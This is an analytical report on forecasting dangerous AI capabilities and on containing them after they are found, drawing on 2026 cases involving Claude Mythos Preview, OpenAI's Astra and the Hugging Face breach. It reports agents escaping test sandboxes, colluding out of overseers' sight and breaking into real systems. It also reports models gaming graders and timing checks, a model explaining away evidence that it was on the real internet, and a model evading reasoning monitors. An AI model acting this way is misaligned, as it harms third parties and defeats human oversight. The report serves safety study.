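A developer could measure the loss on virology texts alone. This would help, but the developer would still have to work out how much more useful a model with a lower loss on those texts would be to someone in a laboratory. It can only learn this from existing models, and the relationship may change for a larger one. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gives an example. One test asked models to judge whether a bet had been sensible given what the gambler knew when placing it, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, which suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it answered almost every question correctly.

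Scaling laws also describe only pre-training. Much of a recent model's usefulness for long tasks comes from later reinforcement learning on writing code and using tools.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, a developer could test one model, find no dangerous abilities, and then train a larger model that has them, without any warning.

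Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the models. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two strict measures, which give no credit for nearly right answers. When they scored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved gradually. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a strict enough measure.

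For example, suppose that a task has ten independent steps, that each has the same chance of success, and that a single failure ruins the task.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.8^10 ≈ 11% |
| 95% | 0.95^10 ≈ 60% |

Someone who measured only complete successes would see a model that could not do the task, then one that occasionally could, then one that usually could, even though the success rate on each step had risen steadily from 50% to 95%.

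Schaeffer and colleagues give developers a reason to measure partial progress, but their argument offers limited reassurance. An attacker who completes nine steps of a ten-step break-in often gains nothing, so the strict measure, which counts only completed tasks, may be the one that matters for harm. Small errors in estimating success per step also greatly change forecasts of the strict measure. If a developer predicts 80% success per step on a ten-step task and the true rate is between 75% and 85%, the chance of completing the task is between about 6% and 20%. Measuring partial progress also requires someone to have already thought of the task and broken it into steps.

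Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's score on multiple-choice tests depends on how it divides probability among the wrong answers as well as on how much it gives the right one. That division changes irregularly as models grow, so the score may be hard to forecast even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

### How accurate recent forecasts have been

People have underestimated how soon models would pass difficult tests. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters when an AI system would match a team of leading virologists on questions about failed experiments. Most of the specialists expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it when the study came out. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own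 specialities.

Statistical forecasts have done better, but not consistently. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues used past models' scores to predict results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems and systems with only basic tools would solve 54%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, slightly below the first prediction, but models with basic tools were solving more than 70%, far above the second. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

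By contrast, forecasters overestimated what novices could do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on a sequence of laboratory tasks. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

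| Forecast | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches a team of leading virologists on a written test | After 2030 | By mid-2025 |
| Best systems on SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | About 81% |
| Systems with basic tools on the same test | 54% | More than 70% |
| Novices with AI complete the core laboratory work | 27% | 5.2% |
| Novices with only the internet do so | 12% | 6.6% |

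Experts predicted that models would gain the relevant knowledge years later than they did, but overestimated by several times how much that knowledge would help a beginner in the lab. A developer therefore can't correct its forecasts just by assuming that everything will happen sooner.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the clearest recent case of a model with unexpectedly strong dangerous abilities. Anthropic decided not to release it generally, largely because it was so good at attacking computer systems. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix faults before similar models became widely available.

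A model may be able to find vulnerabilities, which are faults in a program that someone could misuse, without being able to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way with 29 more.

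The researchers also ran both models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model caused from each point, from tier 1 (a simple crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program's execution). Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

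This result bears on the dispute about emergence because Anthropic used a graded scale rather than recording only success or failure. Opus 4.6 made some progress on the lower tiers, but its single crash at tier 3 gave little warning that the next model would reach tier 5. Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

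Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, and point out that the same improvements make the model better at repairing software. This is Anthropic's own account of its training, which outsiders can't check. It is plausible, though, because Anthropic did train the model to program well, and writing an exploit requires close reading of code, a theory about how the program will behave, and many rounds of trial and error. A developer that reviewed its training goals for dangerous ones would have found better programming among them, but almost every frontier model is trained for that, so the review would not have distinguished this model from others.

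The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has confirmed part of this. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

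The average therefore rose by six steps while the completion rate went from zero to 30%, much as in the ten-step example. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a completion rate of 30% would imply

0.30^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

success at each step. To complete the attack in 60% of attempts, a model would need only 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how little a model may have to improve to double its success rate.

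AISI notes that in its simulation the model started with network access, had no active defenders to contend with, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if it already had network access, but that the test does not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### How surprising Mythos Preview was

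Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. A developer that had planned its safeguards from this trend would not have expected a model this capable until about November.

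The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults if someone had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic publicised. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

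Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploit development was real and large, while the advance in finding vulnerabilities may have been modest. Anthropic's tests support both conclusions. The surprise was therefore fairly narrow, but it involved the ability to turn a software fault into an attack.

Anthropic's tiers had no part in the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so a developer following only those thresholds could have released the model to everyone.

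### Testing a model before training ends

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would probably have very strong general abilities, and it was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review covered how the model might behave on the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's later testing showed that the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without help.

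A developer saves snapshots of a model's weights during training, and testers can examine each one. A snapshot may lack abilities that the finished model will have, because it has been trained on less data and may not yet have practised using tools or persisting with a long task. If it fails to break into a computer, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or only practice in applying it. They have to fine-tune the snapshot to find out.

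Two snapshots of the same model can differ greatly, as Mythos Preview shows. According to Epoch AI, an early version was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Some outsiders had tested the early version and reasonably concluded that the model was unexceptional.

AISI also found a difference, reporting in May that a newer snapshot completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten in its first evaluation. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain that change. But the newer snapshot also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial plant's systems, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. In the first evaluation, Mythos Preview had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial ones.

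Slow tests are the most likely to use an old snapshot. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score. Trials with human participants took too long for that, so staff ran them on one earlier snapshot with its refusals removed. They judged from automated test scores that this snapshot and the released model had similar abilities. This is a sensible shortcut, but it assumes that automated tests would reveal any important difference between the two, and human trials are needed partly because automated tests miss things.

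Ordinary mistakes can also distort test results. Anthropic disclosed that late in the process it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. In one set of tests, a software fault had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and staff had to rerun the tests on Opus 4.6. The corrected scores did not change the company's earlier decisions.

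Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was meant to leave room for errors like these, but nobody had a unit for measuring the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview before testing both.

### Getting the best performance out of a finished model

Even after its weights are fixed, a model's abilities depend on how people use it. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it many attempts, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or fine-tune it on examples of the task. They may also build a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model's output back to it, runs its code and keeps notes, so that the model can work through a long task.

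The gains from a better scaffold can be as large as those from a new model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, its much stronger successor, achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold.

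In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each of many such improvements. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than twentyfold, though they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single fivefold gain would have used up most of Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

More computation during use also improves a model's performance. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network attack, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The results therefore show what the model can do with that many tokens, and a determined attacker might use more.

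The number of attempts matters because an attacker often needs to succeed only once. A model that completes an attack in 30% of attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

of succeeding at least once in five. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model can do something once in 1,000 attempts, testers who try ten times will see nothing 99% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand.

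A test that finds a dangerous capability is much more informative than one that doesn't. If a model writes a working exploit, testers know that it can. If it doesn't, it may still be able to, because the testers may have used the wrong tools, stopped too soon or been unlucky. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Biologists face a similar asymmetry with animal tests, but a frozen sample of a virus keeps the properties it had when they tested it, whereas a model with the same weights may do more next year because someone has written a better scaffold.

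For several years, developers relied on their models' failing test scores to show that the models were safe. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at METR, described the argument that a model that can't pass a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. This argument worked while models were bad at the quizzes. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

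High scores rule out that argument without proving that the model is dangerous, which is how Anthropic ended up in its zone of ambiguity. Tests of AI research ability have led to a similar problem. Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance across Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the tasks could no longer show that it fell short of the company's threshold. Anthropic turned to more subjective evidence. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. The company relied mainly on its experience of using the model every day, which suggested that the model was not close to replacing senior staff. It acknowledged that outsiders would find this evidence hard to check.

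### Testing the effect on people

For biological weapons, what someone can do with a model usually matters more than what the model can do by itself, because a person still has to do the physical work. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on what people can do with a model.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Each participant worked alone in a BSL-2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made was of a kind used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included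 irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no classifiers to block dangerous answers. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but a gap of this size could fairly easily arise by chance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended almost every session, the gap was larger and less likely to be due to chance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages of the work that the researchers tracked.

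This is only weak evidence that the models were useless, but it is better evidence that they were not transformative. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no benefit or a moderate one, but not with a fivefold benefit.

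The participants' behaviour helps explain why models with excellent test scores gave such modest help. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. The trial could understate the risk, because more skilled users might have got more help from the same models. It could also overstate the risk, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to carry out the tasks as one continuous process.

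Novices with AI do much better on biology tasks that need no bench work. In a study of such tasks by Scale Labs (part of the AI company Scale), the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI consistently outperformed novices who had only internet search, and on several tests they also outperformed trained experts. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 the models supplied much of the knowledge and rather little of the manual skill. A threshold based on whether a model significantly helps beginners make a weapon depends on both knowledge and skill.

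### A test that takes longer than a model lasts

The wet-lab trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. Six days later, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The researchers had given participants the newest models they could, adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out during the trial. Developers had since replaced all of these models.

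A rough calculation shows how much may have changed. METR measures progress by the length of software task that a model can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI cites METR's results as implying that this length had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Nearly eight months passed between the first day of the trial and publication, so the length would have grown by a factor of

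2^(7.8 / 4.2) ≈ 3.6

The help that models give novices in laboratory work may have grown more slowly than their software skills, but nobody can tell from the trial how much help the models of February 2026 would have provided.

One of the trial's organisers writes in an essay for METR that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an experiment of this kind. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model. If the trials show which quick tests predict real help, developers can put more trust in those tests between trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than some written tests cost to develop, so money is not the main obstacle. However, four people had to concentrate on the trial for more than a year.

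The proposal assumes that a developer can correct a mistake later. A company that runs a model on its own machines can strengthen the safeguards if a trial shows they are too weak, but it can't do that for a model whose weights anyone can download. The essay also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop. On this view, a developer uses the trial to decide when to rely on protections it already has.

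Trials of more serious threats will be harder to run. To learn whether a model helps experts design a new weapon, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts, decide what counts as success at something nobody has done, and keep the results from becoming dangerous. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns this kind of help, so it is likely to have the least direct evidence.

### Hazards that nobody had listed

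Almost all the hazards discussed above are ones that developers had already identified. Anthropic didn't know how good Mythos Preview would be at cyberattacks or at helping with biological weapons, but it had been testing its models for both abilities for years. These cases resemble SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020, when laboratories knew which properties to worry about but didn't yet have measurements of them. A developer can respond with better tests, a larger margin for error, or by assigning the model to a higher safety tier as a precaution.

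Developers can't write a threshold for a hazard that nobody has thought of, like the Marburg virus that monkeys carried in 1967, and they can't forecast an ability that nobody is measuring. The range of possible hazards has also widened since developers wrote their first rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 but can now browse the web, run code and use computers. Each of these abilities brought new risks, and Anthropic expects more.

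Developers are most likely to notice an unlisted hazard by watching what models do. In its tests of research ability, Anthropic checks the full record of each attempt for faults and cheating, and people review the highest-scoring attempts. During the tests of Mythos Preview, staff found two tricks that they had not seen in these tests before. When asked to make a training program run faster, the model moved the computation to a part of the program that was not timed. When asked to forecast a series of numbers, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the results. Had staff looked only at the scores, they would have mistaken the cheating for better research.

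## Can containment be raised once a hazard has been found?

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training can still add safeguards, but how much they help depends on where the model is. The developer can restrict access to the weights or delete them if they are only on its own machines, but it can't get them back once it has published them. Similarly, a laboratory can control the organisms in its freezers more easily than those that have escaped.

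### Recalling a pathogen

When an organism turns out to be more dangerous than expected, a laboratory can stop the work, send the vials to a stricter facility or sterilise them with steam. It can do this quickly because the stricter facilities already exist. These steps do not help anyone who has already caught the organism, so health authorities have to find the infected people before they infect others.

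Health officials contained the SARS virus after it infected laboratory workers in 2003 and 2004. A student in Singapore caught it from a contaminated sample of another virus, and a scientist in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, two researchers at a virology institute caught the virus separately in the spring of 2004. One of them, a postgraduate student, travelled by train between Beijing and Anhui province while she was ill. She infected a nurse and her own mother, who died, and the nurse infected others. Officials announced the first suspected case about four weeks after the student fell ill. They then put close to a thousand people under observation, and the outbreak was over by mid-May, with nine cases in all.

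Some arithmetic shows why a four-week delay was not fatal. Without any controls, a person with SARS infected about three others on average. If isolation and tracing prevent a fraction *f* of those infections, the outbreak shrinks when

3 × (1 − *f*) < 1, or *f* > 2/3

Authorities could reach two-thirds because people with SARS rarely infected anyone before they had symptoms. They didn't have to find every case.

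They have less time with influenza. In 1977, a strain almost identical to ones from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union. It had changed so little that it had probably been frozen in the years between, and many scientists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it. It spread around the world within about a year, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

### Weights that only the developer holds

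An AI developer has most of a laboratory's options as long as the weights stay on its own systems. It can stop training, restrict access to the files, encrypt them or delete them. It can also return to an earlier snapshot, much as a laboratory can regrow a culture from frozen stock. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its training tasks. Staff changed the tasks and resumed from a snapshot taken before the gaming began.

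The rollback worked because the company noticed the behaviour early and had no use for it. A rollback is much less attractive for an ability such as writing exploits, which seems to have come with better programming skill, because the developer would have to give up both.

Strengthening security also takes longer for a model than for a biological sample. A hospital can send a sample to an existing BSL-3 laboratory, but a frontier model runs on a huge cluster of chips, and the company has to secure the cluster while using it. In February, Anthropic began internal use of Mythos Preview, a model it considered a target for well-resourced attackers. In early April, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Staff reduced the number of accounts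 with standing access to the weights and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

Tightening access would not retrieve a copy that someone had already stolen, and the company might never learn of the theft. Unlike taking a vial from a freezer, copying a file leaves the original in place, so only good records of who read the file or how much data left the building would reveal the theft.

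### The Hugging Face breach

Once staff start using a model, securing its weights is no longer enough, because the model can cause harm through its actions, and some of the riskiest early use is testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to carry out long tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got around these controls, contacted each other and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack.

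OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Most already had the answer they needed but expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack did not help the agents.

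OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume without understanding that the agents had been communicating. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's security alarms went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and the company started to shut down the tests only then.

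OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that a newer version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the software using what it had learned from the incident.

The outside investigation has limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and the agents were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident or whether its repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

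### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations in six of them. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

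In the incident with the most serious impact, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. By the end of the month, it had made contact with two victims, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, though this is only a rough guide because four of the six came from the same exercise. At that rate, a team that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one such failure, while a company that runs hundreds of thousands should expect several.

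Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had overlooked. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. US Rep. Casar's office had already written to the company, objecting that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. By the same count, the January incident went undetected for about seven months.

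Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. Claude Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic first took as an encouraging sign, but that model continued in most replays.

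A mistake in the setup and a fault in the model need different remedies. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not stop a reckless model that found another way out, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Testing as a hazardous activity

To find out what a model can do, a developer has to switch off the safeguards that would hide its abilities. Biologists test an organism of unknown danger behind stricter barriers than they expect to need, as NIH did with its mice at Fort Detrick. By contrast, the AI companies in these incidents gave their tests less protection than their products. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

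Both companies have since tightened their testing. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed before each test, check that the task can be solved, tell the model which systems it may access, and monitor each run live. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. This trial resembles the director's check of a cabinet's airflow in a biosafety assessment, although a model, unlike a cabinet, can actively work to defeat containment.

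OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar system of constant monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

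Monitors can fail, however. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on records of the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but some that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

A company may also be wrong about which safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company's classifiers for biological weapons had been in use elsewhere since May 2025 but did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026.

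### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach when its tests of a different model, Astra, raised concerns. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of testing, the company concluded it could not rule out Critical, its highest level, for cyberattacks. The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | What OpenAI did |
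|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls; strengthened protection of the weights |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Might be Critical | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first |
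| 3 September | Critical, with adequate safeguards | Released the model |

The release came only two days after the Critical designation, but OpenAI had begun to apply stricter controls on 7 August, before it had proof of the hazard. Anthropic made a similar precautionary assignment for Claude Opus 4. By the time OpenAI was sure of the hazard, it had been strengthening the safeguards for more than three weeks.

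The problem with the timeline is that staff were training and running Astra under weaker controls until 7 August. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but the company classified Astra by testing it when it was already largely developed. The two-week pause in training was a response to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has "ever broadly deployed". OpenAI limited its release only for advanced cybersecurity work, and ordinary users got a version trained to refuse more requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Further filters are meant to catch much of the remaining 8.5%.

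OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July tests using decoy targets. Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These results are the company's own. OpenAI also reported that Astra sometimes evaded the monitoring software when testers told it to, and that it was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. If later models continue this trend, monitoring, the safeguard that OpenAI expanded most after July, will become less useful.

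### Withdrawing a hosted model

A company that runs a released model on its own machines can turn it off for everyone at once. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

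The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software faults and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nobody had discovered a new ability in the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company called the bypass minor and objected that if a flaw of this size justified a recall, no developer could release anything.

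The suspension lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the US Department of Commerce as the source of the order.

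Companies have also withdrawn hosted models without being ordered to. In April 2025, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That hazard was much smaller than a cyberweapon, but the mechanism for withdrawing the model was the same.

These cases support the argument that hosted models are easier to recall than microbes. The 2005 recall of influenza test kits took weeks and depended on thousands of laboratories, while Anthropic's took only hours. A hosted model cannot multiply in its users' homes, and the company hosting it can return it to service with a better filter. The company may also have records of how people used it. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses.

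But the comparison with microbes works less well for what a model has already produced than it does for the model itself, because a recall only stops future use. If someone spent those first three days finding a fault in a bank's software, they still know about it after the model is gone. Another company can also train its own model on the answers. And an agent that has broken into an outside system may have left something running there.

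Recall also requires someone willing to order it. A laboratory that destroys a dangerous culture loses some research, whereas Anthropic had to cut off a product available to hundreds of millions of people. We can't infer from the speed of the Fable 5 suspension how quickly a company would act on ambiguous evidence from its own tests, with no government order and with competitors ready to take its customers.

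### Published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page and release a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old version or install the new one. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's refusals through further training.

A takedown achieves little once a model's weights have leaked. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Nobody has a list of the people who hold those copies, whereas the maker of the influenza test kits had a list of its customers.

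Tracing is also harder than it was for SARS. Health authorities could end that outbreak without finding every case, because an infected person recovers or dies and stops spreading the virus. A copy of a model works as well as the original until someone deletes it. If investigators deleted 99 copies out of 100, the owner of the last one could replace the others in an afternoon.

Even a developer that never publishes its weights has limited time, because other companies publish theirs. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from a broad index of tests that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different methods, it had put the lag at about a year. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that repeated the Fable 5 demonstration, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights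 of its main models. The task was easy, so repeating it doesn't show Kimi could match Fable 5 on harder ones. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The lag sets a limit on what late containment can achieve. Suppose that an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability 13 weeks after a closed one. If the closed model's developer takes four weeks to discover the ability and five to build safeguards, those safeguards keep the ability out of general circulation for

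13 − 4 − 5 = 4 weeks

With a lag of 52 weeks, the same developer would gain 43 weeks. The lag for a particular ability may differ from the average, though. An open-weight developer that concentrates on programming could catch up on cyberattacks sooner than on biology.

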